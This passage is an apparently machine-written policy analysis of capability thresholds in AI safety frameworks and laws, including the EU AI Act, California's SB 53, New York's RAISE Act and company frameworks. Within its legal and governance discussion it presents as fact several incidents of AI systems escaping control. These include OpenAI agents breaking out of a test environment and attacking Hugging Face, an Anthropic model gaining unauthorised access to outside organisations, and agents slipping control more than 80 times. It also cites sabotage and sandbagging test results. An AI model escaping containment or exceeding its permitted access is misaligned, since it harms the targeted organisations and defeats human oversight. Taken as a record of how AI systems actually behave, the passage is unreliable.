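2. While the doubt lasts, the default decides whether safeguards apply, whatever form the threshold takes.
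3. The doubt can last for most of the time that a model is in wide use.
4. Clear cases come out the same way under any sensible threshold, so the doubtful ones are where the wording makes a difference.

The first premise is well supported in biology, and Anthropic observed more generally that a model's status takes longer to determine as it nears a threshold. The third premise fits Opus 4 but not Astra's cyber abilities, where the doubt lasted 25 days. The default still had some effect in that case, because without it OpenAI could have delayed its new controls until September. The fourth premise is plausible, though a badly designed test can also get clear cases wrong.

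The second premise is the weakest, because a defender of bright lines can answer that a fixed score leaves no doubt about whether a model has crossed the line, even if people still disagree about whether the model is dangerous. In that case, the choice to use a fixed score has already determined the decision.

As a rough check, the table applies a hypothetical bright-line policy, based only on the two virology tasks, to the results from May 2025 and compares it with a judgement based on all of Anthropic's evidence. If the policy requires safeguards once the ability is shown, a model that scores above 80% on either task needs them. If it requires them until the ability is ruled out, a model needs them unless it scores below 50% on both.

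| Form | Needs ASL-3 once the ability is shown | Needs ASL-3 until the ability is ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Bright line on the virology tasks | Opus 4 | Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 |
| Judgement on all the evidence | Neither | Opus 4, as Anthropic decided |

Switching the default changes the answer for one model under each form, and switching the form does the same under each default, so the two matter equally in this tiny sample. The default would have mattered more if the bright line had required more than 80% on both tasks to show the ability, because neither model would have met it. The argument's conclusion is therefore too strong, but a policy that specifies a test or a description without a default is still seriously incomplete.

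The default also affects who pays for better evidence. If safeguards apply only once someone shows that a model has the ability, a developer has little to gain from a rigorous test, which can only bring it new obligations. A developer that wants to drop safeguards has a reason to fund the research if they apply until someone rules the ability out. That incentive is weaker when the developer judges its own evidence, because lowering the standard of proof costs less than running a trial. Anthropic's phrase "sufficiently far below" did not specify how confident the company had to be, and the company's treatment of Sonnet 4 shows how easily a requirement to rule out an ability can become a requirement only that nobody has proved it.

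### When every model is in doubt

As models improve, a "cannot rule out" test may come to cover every strong model. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper relatives of Astra. OpenAI treats both as High in biology and cybersecurity, even though it describes Luna as its fastest and most cost-efficient model. The High threshold therefore no longer distinguishes among the three GPT-6 models in those areas.

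Requiring a safeguard whenever a developer cannot rule out an ability may be acceptable if every strong model should have that safeguard anyway. The developer could then make it a standing requirement and spend its testing budget elsewhere. The rule is a much bigger problem when the safeguard is a halt, because the developer might never be able to start again.

Higher thresholds can still distinguish between models if some tests are hard enough for models to fail. OpenAI concluded that Astra did not need to be treated as Critical in biology because it fell short on all four of the current tests for that level. On one test, in which models predict how changes to a protein affect its function, Astra's best score was 0.40, below the indicative threshold of 0.60. But OpenAI describes such thresholds as preliminary and difficult to set, and it based three of the four partly on a survey of 14 outside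 experts. The reliability of its conclusion therefore depends partly on those experts' guesses about which scores would be worrying.

Doubt is also a weak argument for persuading others to act, as Anthropic found with biology. A company that says "we cannot rule it out" is describing the limits of its own knowledge, and a competitor or a minister can fairly reply that nobody has shown any danger. If the company then pauses alone, it may fall behind its competitors without changing their behaviour, and people may take its next warning less seriously.

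OpenAI's two announcements about Astra illustrate the difference. The 7 August statement contained no test scores, so outsiders had to take the company's concern on trust. By early September, OpenAI could point to working demonstrations, flaws that the software's makers could confirm, and an outside tester's results. A 10% chance of danger may be enough to justify a developer protecting its own model, but a government that wants to restrict a whole industry will probably need evidence closer to what OpenAI had in September.

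## Thresholds written into law

A company that breaks its own safety framework may lose some trust. When the threshold is written into law, the company can also lose money or the right to sell a model, so regulators and judges must be able to apply the wording, as well as the company's own staff.

### What penalties require

A law that punishes people has to give them fair notice of what it requires, which is why Montana's speed provision failed in court. American courts tolerate vaguer wording when the penalty is a civil fine, but developers still need to know whether a law covers them. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that a developer who is unsure may spend too much on compliance out of caution or break the law by accident.

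The law should also treat developers of equally capable models alike. If each developer interprets a phrase such as "significantly help" for itself, a cautious one will take on duties that a careless one avoids.

To enforce a legal threshold, the state has to prove a breach to a judge who may know little about AI. If the threshold is set in training compute, the state can use records such as chip orders and electricity bills as evidence. If it depends on whether a model gives meaningful help with a weapon, experts for each side would dispute whether the model does. Hirst and Hossain of the law firm Jenner & Block report that California's attorney general planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" for such work.

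A bright line gives companies clearer notice, treats them more equally and makes violations easier to prove. But numbers go out of date in a way that a word like "reasonable" does not, and laws are slow to amend. Anthropic revised its policy at least three times in the first seven months of 2026, while a legislature may need years to change one number. A legislature can let an agency set the number instead, though *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* warns that companies can challenge an agency's definition on more grounds than one written in a statute. The Supreme Court also weakened US agencies in 2024 by ruling that judges need no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law.

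Bright lines in law are therefore easiest to justify where the fact is easy to prove and a mistake does limited harm. Those conditions hold when deciding which companies must write a safety framework, since a company caught by mistake has to do some extra paperwork, but not when deciding whether a model could help kill thousands of people. Lawmakers in Europe, California and New York have mostly used numerical thresholds for the first decision and verbal descriptions for the second.

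### The EU's rebuttable presumption

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A model belongs to this group if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. To make this open-ended standard usable, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

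A presumption holds until someone rebuts it. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can then argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics. For example, a provider that used 2 × 10²⁵ operations on a training method that worked poorly could submit test results showing that its model performs far below the leading models. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk.

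The Commission can also designate a model below the line, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII of the Act lists seven criteria for this:

- the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model);
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the amount of training compute;
- the kinds of input and output the model handles;
- results on benchmarks and other tests, including how autonomous the model is;
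- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users have access;
- the number of registered end users.

Two of these concern popularity, so a model could in principle qualify partly because very many people depend on it. A provider that disagrees can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes the compute line as sufficient but not necessary for a model to count as systemically risky. However, it is sufficient only until a provider rebuts the presumption. The line therefore determines who has the burden of proof. The provider must make the case against classifying a model above it, and the Commission must make the case for classifying a model below it.

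The Commission can change the number itself through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object, normally within three months. The Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so. Under California's law, a state agency will recommend changes to the definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can make them.

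### Tiers that companies write for themselves

Once the Act covers a model, its provider must assess and reduce the systemic risks. The Act leaves limits on dangerous capabilities to the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission and published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act.

The code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The company defines its own risk tiers for each one, but must base them on what a model can do. It may add other measures, such as estimates of risk. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the level the model has already reached. The company must also leave a safety margin for errors such as weak elicitation, and explain why its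 tiers keep the risk acceptable.

A company can satisfy the "measurable" requirement without naming a score, and even Anthropic's threshold of doubled progress presumably counts as measurable. The requirement for a tier its models have not reached is stricter, because the company must describe the next level of danger in advance. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no cyber level above Critical, so after Astra reached Critical, a company relying on those levels alone would have had to write another.

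### Europe's first cases

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine would be €300 million.

The Commission's AI Office first used its powers in response to incidents, not thresholds. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October, after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient. OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment that summer and attacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Reuters reported on 4 December that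 both companies could expect formal investigations, according to Cyprus News Agency's *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (2026).

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) notes that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. Counting operations cannot settle the dispute, because a model may be far above 10²⁵ operations and still legally be in development. The exemption looks weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI had just released it.

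### California, New York and Washington

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and make no misleading statements about whether they do. The framework must explain how the company defines and assesses its thresholds for dangerous abilities, but the company can choose what form those thresholds take.

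Such a framework has to address catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by an unsupervised model, or a model evading control. Despite these numbers, the definition does not provide a bright line in advance, because victims can be counted only after a disaster. Before one, somebody has to judge what is foreseeable and material.

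New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed used spending on computing to determine which developers it covered. It also covered some models made by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Amendments agreed with the governor brought the law close to California's and replaced the spending test with California's revenue test. New York kept some differences, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents and fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

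| Law | Who or what it covers | What someone has to judge | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Models above 10²⁵ operations, by presumption, and others that the Commission designates | Whether the provider has assessed and reduced systemic risk | Commission can enforce it since August |
| SB 53, California | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Catastrophic risk, under thresholds the company writes | In force |
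| RAISE Act, New York | Much the same as California | Much the same as California | Starts in January 2027 |
| SB 1047, California | Models above 10²⁶ operations that cost over $100 million to train | Whether the developer took reasonable care to avoid critical harm | Vetoed in September 2024 |

SB 1047 would have gone further than its successor, SB 53, by giving developers a legal duty of reasonable care, whatever their own safety plans required, and by letting the attorney general sue for damages after a disaster. The governor vetoed SB 1047, and SB 53 instead holds companies mainly to promises they choose themselves.

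SB 53 also has fixed rules on reporting. Companies generally have 15 days to report a loss of control that causes injury or damage, and 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The attack on Hugging Face, the most alarming incident of the law's first year, triggered no duty to report, and OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily. In August the company asked California to extend the law to models in training and evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It proposed covering conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. One technology executive told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra costs could also protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, and OpenAI had warned a year earlier that early-stage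 teams often cannot absorb such costs. A revenue test removes much of that objection by exempting smaller companies.

Federal law might yet override state AI laws (pre-emption). Thirty-six state attorneys general announced in November 2025 that they opposed a plan to do this through the annual defence bill (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025). Congress left the provision out. President Trump then signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law. The closest equivalent to a federal threshold was the reporting duty in the 2023 executive order, since revoked, which set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

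### How well compute stands in for danger

Lawmakers like training compute because a developer can calculate it before training begins. A common estimate for language models is six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of one) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs

6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations,

just under the EU line. With 20 trillion tokens it would need 1.2 × 10²⁵ and cross it. The developer chooses both quantities, so it knows months ahead which side its model will fall on. It can also choose to stop just short, as Nvidia did with its chips.

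Improving algorithms are the biggest problem for a fixed compute threshold. Epoch AI estimated that they halve the compute needed for a given level of performance every eight months, or 4.5 times in three years. At that rate, the performance that took 10²⁵ operations when EU negotiators agreed on that threshold in December 2023 would now take about 10²⁵ / 2⁴·⁵, or 4 × 10²³. Epoch's range of 4.5 to 14.3 months per halving gives 4 × 10²² to 2 × 10²⁴. So a model well below the threshold today can perform as well as the models the negotiators had in mind.

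OpenAI's GPT OSS 20B, the small open model from August 2025, shows this happening. OpenAI put the training of its larger sibling at 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips and that of the small model at roughly a tenth as much. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. Even if every chip had run at full speed throughout, the small model would have used

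210,000 × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 8 × 10²³ operations.

That is less than a tenth of the EU threshold and less than a hundredth of California's. Yet the model scored nearly twice as high on Vals AI's programming test as GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024. This shows that the operation count is a poor measure of ability once training methods change, though the score does not make the small model dangerous, since the test covers programming and not weapons.

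Distillation widens the gap between training compute and capability, because a small model can benefit from the compute used to train a larger one. The EU AI Act partly addresses this by counting the compute used to generate synthetic training data. The compute used to run a model is harder to include. Grok 4 Fast did far better on the same programming test when it reasoned before answering, but extra reasoning after release doesn't add to a model's training compute.

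Ball and Ramakrishnan add in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that training compute is becoming harder to define. Training runs fail and restart from a saved copy, so a regulator must decide whether to count the lost work. If a model keeps learning after release, its training never ends. A covered model might also discover a more efficient design for a successor that falls below the threshold. Lawmakers can write rules for each of these cases, but if two states write different rules, the same model could be covered in only one of them.

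The same number can also become over-inclusive. As chips get cheaper, more companies will train models above 10²⁶ operations, including many models far from the frontier. Different versions of SB 1047 addressed under-inclusion and over-inclusion. The May 2024 version also covered any model that could be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024, which would have included newer models that needed less compute to reach that performance. The final version dropped that clause and exempted models that cost less than $100 million to train, even if they exceeded 10²⁶ operations.

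The two drafts imply different aims. A compute threshold meant to cover models that reach a fixed level of danger should fall as algorithms improve, while one meant to cover only the few most advanced models should rise as training runs grow. A legislature has to choose between these aims before anyone can tell whether its threshold is out of date.

### Covering companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather apply the law to large developers as organisations. The trigger could be a company's total annual spending on AI research or computing. They estimate that five to ten American firms work at the frontier. As a precedent, they cite finance and insurance, where regulators already supervise companies because risky products change too quickly to regulate one by one.

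This approach avoids most of the problems with counting operations. A company could not escape the law by making a model smaller or by moving computation from training to use. The law would also cover activities not tied to a single model, such as protecting secret algorithms or watching for sabotage by staff. It would have suited the problems of summer 2026, which came from how companies ran their tests.

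A test based on a company's revenue or spending can miss a small company with a dangerous model. Such a company could start from weights that a larger developer has published, or distil a stronger model, and spend very little. Under SB 53's revenue test, a laboratory with billions in investment and no product to sell could also train frontier models for years and avoid the heaviest duties, because its revenue would stay below $500 million. A spending test would close that gap.

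Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger also determines only who has to comply. A regulator supervising a large developer still has to decide when a particular model requires stronger safeguards, and Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that some requirements might focus on the properties of models. SB 53 already combines the two approaches by setting a threshold in computing operations for the model and one in revenue for the company. It then leaves the company to assess danger under its own framework. A dispute tested that arrangement soon after the law took effect.

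### GPT-5.3-Codex: a company's wording as state law

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the model was the first to pass the preset lines on all three of the company's cyber tests. In one test, it completed 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, compared with 8 for its predecessor. OpenAI did not regard these results as proof that the model had reached High, but could not rule out that it had.

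OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires several safeguards for a model rated High in cybersecurity. Some of them protect against misalignment, meaning a model that deceives its developers or works against their intentions, when OpenAI uses the model internally on a large scale. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, read the framework as requiring these misalignment safeguards for any model rated High in cybersecurity. It accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without them and so breaking SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

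OpenAI replied that the safeguards apply only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified its intention in the system card. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, did not think the wording was ambiguous at all.

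OpenAI's reading partly fits the clause's purpose, since a model that cannot act alone for long has fewer chances to do harm unnoticed. But the company published the clarification at the same time as the model it exempted. The Midas Project argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

On OpenAI's reading, someone still has to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy. The company admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this, so it relied on proxy tasks and its experts' judgement, and concluded that the model had not demonstrated the ability. The evidence in its own system card was mixed. The network attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", but the model solved none of the challenges in planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks set by Irregular, an outside tester.

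OpenAI in effect used two burdens of proof for one model. It applied the cyber safeguards because it could not rule out the cyber ability, but withheld the misalignment safeguards because nobody had shown that the model had the relevant autonomy. If it had applied the first test to autonomy as well, it would probably have needed the misalignment safeguards even on its own reading of the clause.

The omission may have mattered. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, scored GPT-5.3-Codex at 0.88 out of 1 on tasks with instructions to sabotage AI research, up from 0.66 for its predecessor. Apollo found little covert deception, but warned that the gain could weaken safety arguments based on what a model is unable to do.

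If the wording of a safety framework is unclear, a court would have to decide who benefits. Judges usually read doubtful penal laws in the defendant's favour, because people need fair notice. That argument is weaker for a company that wrote the rule and could have clarified it before the release. Contract law often does the opposite and reads an unclear term against whoever drafted it. SB 53 does not specify which approach applies to a safety framework, though it excuses statements about compliance that a company makes reasonably and in good faith.

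No court had ruled on the two readings by early December 2026, and the attorney general's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating. The attack on Hugging Face in July made OpenAI's reading less useful to it for its newer models, because those models had operated on their own for days. The Midas Project's founder then asked where the safeguards were now, according to Nolan (2026), *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has crossed its own red lines*.

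California sued OpenAI over that attack in November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges, among other things, that the company failed to comply with its internal policies and admitted that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The laws it names at the outset, on unfair competition and public nuisance, are old, open-ended standards. The unfair-competition law lets the state rely on breaches of other statutes, so the case may still involve SB 53.

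Meanwhile it had become less clear which of OpenAI's documents the law enforces. In May the company published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet its legal duties. It covers the same four risks as the EU code and commits OpenAI to placing each new model in one of three tiers for each risk. In September the Midas Project alleged at least three breaches of SB 53, and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no tiers in the system cards for GPT-5.6 or Astra. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied and called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, but that framework has no category for loss of control. A judge could decide this allegation much more easily than the one from February, because checking whether a system card contains a tier doesn't require defining autonomy.

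A law that holds companies to their own safety frameworks gives them a reason to promise less or to word their promises vaguely. SB 53 was not yet in force when xAI released a model that exceeded the company's own limit on dishonesty. A similar release in early 2026, with the law in force, would have been a simple case for a prosecutor. xAI removed the limit in June, so a prosecutor would now have no number to compare a model's results against. There is no evidence that the law prompted the change, and a company may revise its framework as long as it publishes the new version with its reasons.

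SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI said publicly in August that stronger safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A developer that expects a delay to cost more than the fine has little financial reason to choose the stricter reading of an unclear clause.

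## Designs that combine tests and judgement

A developer can use a fixed test to decide when a model needs a close look and an open-ended standard to decide whether it is dangerous. The EU's compute threshold works a little like this, since crossing it creates a presumption that a provider can rebut. In the usual design for dangerous abilities, the developer first runs an inexpensive test that is deliberately easy to pass. If the model passes, experts judge from all the evidence whether it has reached the capability threshold.

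Part of the attraction is cost. In the invented example used earlier, a fixed test cost $0.2 million per model and a full expert judgement $1.2 million. Suppose that 455 of every 1,000 models pass the test, as in the earlier example of an informative one. Testing every model and judging only those that pass then costs an average of

0.2 + 0.455 × 1.2 ≈ $0.75 million

per model, about 38% less than judging them all.

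Judgement can correct a test's false alarms but not its misses, because nobody looks closely at a model that the test did not flag. The test therefore has to flag models well before they become dangerous, and it is hard to work out how early.

### From alert to decision: Gemini 3 Pro

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses this design for its "critical capability levels". To set a level, Google identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm and the minimum abilities it would need to do so. A model reaches the cyber level, for example, if it gives attackers enough uplift with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", which is an open-ended standard. Each level has an alert threshold, meant to flag a model that might reach the level before its next full assessment. The latest version, 3.1, also has lower "tracked" levels for harm that would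 be significant but not severe.

Gemini 3 Pro set off the cyber alert in November 2025, under the previous version. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes what happened at each stage:

1. Google's researchers studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the past 15 years. They asked specialists what each phase of an attack had cost and how much of it AI might automate.
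2. With an outside partner, they built 50 hacking challenges, 12 of them hard. Testers gave models between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counted it as solved if any attempt worked.
3. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models, and this set off the alert. It had found unintended shortcuts in two of them, but Google's experts thought it could probably have solved those properly and counted them anyway.
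4. The experts then turned to 13 harder challenges that simulate whole attacks. The model completed none of them from start to finish, and Google decided that it had not reached the critical level.
5. Google kept its cyber safeguards in place as a precaution.

Google may well have been right, but the last test was weaker evidence than it looks. Zero successes in 13 challenges is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a model that can solve about a fifth of such challenges. The cyber level also concerns uplift, and a model that completes no attack alone may still be very useful to an attacker who can carry out the one stage at which it fails. How far the model got in each of the 13 challenges would have been more informative than the number it completed.

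A late judgement mainly delays the release. Google has to assess a new frontier model before releasing it to outside users, though a small group of trusted testers may get it sooner if an internal body accepts the risk. Version 3.1 of Google's framework gives the experts no deadline, and training can continue while they work. The first version, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, was more explicit that the company would pause deployment or development, or run more precise tests, if a model set off an alert before the safeguards were ready. A company can also turn on temporary safeguards after an alert and use the judgement to decide whether to keep them, much as OpenAI did while it was assessing Astra.

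### Tripwires and a template for smaller developers

Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) focuses on tripwire capabilities, which are abilities so dangerous that a model with one would need strong and possibly expensive safeguards. It pairs these capabilities with tests that are harder than they need to be.

If a test is harder than the dangerous job, a model that passes it can almost certainly do the job, while a failure leaves the question open. An alarm is informative mainly when a model fails it, so using both tests leaves experts to judge only the models that pass the alarm but fail the harder test. Google's 13 simulated attacks were probably harder than the cyber level requires, since a model can provide uplift without completing an attack. A pass would have settled whether the model had reached the level, but Google used the failures as evidence that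 it had not.

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for companies whose models are still behind the frontier. The company may treat a model as safe from catastrophic risk while three conditions hold:

- It scores below the leading models of early 2024, or another chosen date, on every general benchmark on a list.
- It scores well below experts and leading models on cheap tests related to weapons, hacking and AI research.
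- The company has not specially trained it on biological or chemical data.

If any condition fails, fuller measures take effect immediately. METR leaves the pass marks blank but supplies reference scores. On one set of questions about laboratory protocols, human experts scored 79%, OpenAI's o1-preview 73.1% and GPT-4o 57.4%, so a cautious company might set its pass mark at 50%.

Under the fuller measures, the company looks for tasks that any model with the dangerous ability could do, then tries as hard as an attacker might to get its own model to do them. An internal committee and an outside organisation decide which abilities the company has ruled out. If the company cannot confirm within four weeks that its security is adequate for the model's abilities, the template requires it to halt frontier development until it can. The company repeats the whole process for any model with four times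 the effective compute of the last one assessed, and at least every six months.

Magic's 2024 policy, which uses a LiveCodeBench score as its trigger, is the closest real example of the first stage. METR suggests the same benchmark and gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 48.8% as a reference. Almost any new model now exceeds that score, so a company that kept the early-2024 threshold could skip the first stage.

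### How early the alarm should go off

The gap between the alarm and the danger is the safety margin. It has to last until the next round of tests, then while experts reach a judgement, and then while engineers finish the safeguards. If effective compute grows by a factor of *G* a year and these periods add up to *t* months, the margin must be at least

*G*^(*t*/12).

In Anthropic's illustration of normal progress, effective compute grows ninefold a year. If a company tests every six months, takes one month to judge the results and needs two months for safeguards, the margin has to cover nine months of growth, a factor of 9^0.75, or about 5.2. The test should therefore be triggered by a model with less than a fifth of the effective compute at which the danger begins.

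| Time the margin must last | Margin if effective compute grows 9-fold a year | Margin if progress doubles (81-fold a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7 times | 3 times |
| 6 months | 3 times | 9 times |
| 9 months | 5.2 times | 27 times |

A sixfold margin lasts almost ten months at the slower pace but less than five at the faster one. At the faster pace, a model could therefore go from raising no alarm to posing real danger between two rounds of testing if the company tests every six months. Testing again after every fourfold increase would help, but a model just short of that increase would have a margin of only about 1.5 times left, which lasts about a month at the faster pace. Google's framework allows the company to test more often or adjust its alerts when progress makes the margin inadequate, though it does not specify how fast that progress has to be.

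Anthropic assumed a sixfold margin in its 2023 policy but later found that it could not establish one. It disclosed in an October 2024 review that it had not designed its tests in one area to provide the margin, because its techniques could not give confident predictions. It had relied on observation and rough estimates instead. Anthropic thought this posed little risk while abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but accepted that it might need numerical predictions later. The new policy required only informal estimates.

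Setting the alarm is difficult because the margin is an amount of compute and the alarm is a score, so someone has to convert one into the other. Suppose that a model becomes dangerous when it scores 80% on a test, and that each doubling of effective compute adds 10 points. A sixfold margin is about 2.6 doublings, or 26 points, so the alarm should be set at 54%. If the model actually becomes dangerous at 65%, the same alarm leaves a margin of only 11 points, or a factor of 2.1, which lasts about four months even at the slower pace.

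Nobody can confirm the score at which models become dangerous until they have tested a dangerous model. Scores can also jump. OpenAI's models gained 49 points on hacking exercises between August and November 2025, nearly twice the margin in this example. A company can allow for such jumps by setting the alarm at a lower score, but this causes more false alarms.

### Tests with an expiry date

An expiry date would limit how long a test stays in force after it stops being informative. After that date, a low score would no longer count as evidence of safety unless someone had renewed or replaced the test.

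Companies revise their frameworks. METR found an update policy in all twelve company policies it compared, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page lists four versions of its framework between May 2024 and April 2026. But permission to update is weaker than an expiry date, because an old test remains valid until someone changes it. Google's yearly review is also slow when a test can go from informative to nearly saturated in three months.

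Google has done more than its schedule requires. By the time of the Gemini 3 Pro report, it had retired several cyber tests that added little information and ordered the 13 harder challenges because it expected the first set to become too easy for models. The new challenges were ready just in time, since Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the first set.

Replacing a test creates a chance to weaken it, and a revision of Google's biology alert in 2025 shows how hard this is to judge from outside. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had set off the alert, and at first Google could not rule out that the model had reached the critical level. After further analysis, the company concluded that it had not. Google then revised its framework to reflect real-world harm more closely, and Gemini 3 Pro did not set off the new alert, even though it did notably better than Deep Think on questions about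 cloning DNA. (On virology troubleshooting there was no significant change.)

The old alert may have been too sensitive. Google's red-teamers found that Gemini 3 Pro mostly saved people time and rarely gave them enough detail to act on. But the report gives no result for Gemini 3 Pro under the old alert, so readers can't tell how much difference the revision made.

The rule also has to cover cases where a test expires before its replacement is ready. The cautious default is to act as if the alarm had gone off, which gives the company a reason to finish the new test on time.

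### An independent decider

Moving the final judgement outside the company addresses the conflict of interest, which neither a better alarm nor a newer test can remove. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all decide for themselves whether their models have crossed a threshold. In 2025 OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group decided that o3 did not reach the High threshold in biology, although o3 had outscored most expert virologists on troubleshooting questions. The laboratory trial that summer partly supported that decision, but nobody outside the company had a vote. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the latest version, welcomes most of the changes but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

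Anthropic gives outside reviewers an advisory role in its risk assessments. Under its July 2026 policy, Anthropic may not choose a reviewer with a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff, and an independent trust must approve the choice. The reviewer receives an almost unredacted report and is asked to publish comments within 30 days. METR and MCNAIR have both published reviews. But the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally make the decision, and METR's criticism of the February 2026 report did not oblige Anthropic to change its conclusion.

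Even this review is required only if the trust requests one, or if the report is heavily redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automated AI research. When the company announced in November 2026 that it had met that threshold, it did not name a model that had done so. It is therefore unclear whether any model counts as highly capable, or whether the next heavily redacted report needs an outside review.

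The European Commission decides disputes over the EU's compute presumption, but those decisions only settle which models the law covers. An independent body that ruled on dangerous abilities would need far more expertise and access than that requires. METR's assessment of Anthropic's pace took more than eleven weeks, longer than many developers would wait to release a model. The body might also be too cautious, since people would blame it for a disaster but rarely for delaying a useful product. It would also still have to interpret the same vague words. Using a panel of several reviewers would help with that, given how often the software maintainers in METR's study disagreed with earlier expert decisions.

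### Risk reports instead of a verdict

A pass-or-fail finding hides how close a model is to the line and puts pressure on whoever has to announce it. Anthropic's 2026 policy therefore relies more on risk reports, published every three to six months. These cover all the company's released models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks in certain areas. Each report must assess the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic must acknowledge a significant risk even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. If it relies heavily on that comparison to go ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

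GovAI's researchers at first disliked this change, then came to see it more positively. They argued that honesty about constraints is better than a commitment to pause that the company would not keep, and they valued the information about internal models. They also pointed out the main weakness, that no action has to follow a report. A pause would show the world that a company takes the danger seriously, whereas a report in which the company finds an unacceptable risk and still defends a release would attract much less attention.

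Other companies have started to publish similar material. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) combines assessments against the critical levels with broader assessments of the risks from automated research and loss of control. It also covers whether the model recognised that it was being tested on biology or deliberately underperformed on those tests.

Reports still depend on what a company chooses to disclose. Anthropic's public report of August 2026 was more definite about the pace of AI progress than the unredacted version. Requiring the report to state a central estimate and range would have avoided that problem, but it would not have established how to respond to the estimate. A company that publishes risk reports therefore still needs thresholds.

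### If the alarm always goes off, or always wins

The most serious objection to combining a test with a judgement is that the outcome may end up depending on only one of them. If every strong model triggers the test, experts have to judge every strong model, and the company is back to an open-ended standard. The design becomes a bright-line test if nobody dares to overrule the result, since the expert discussion is then an expense that doesn't change the outcome.

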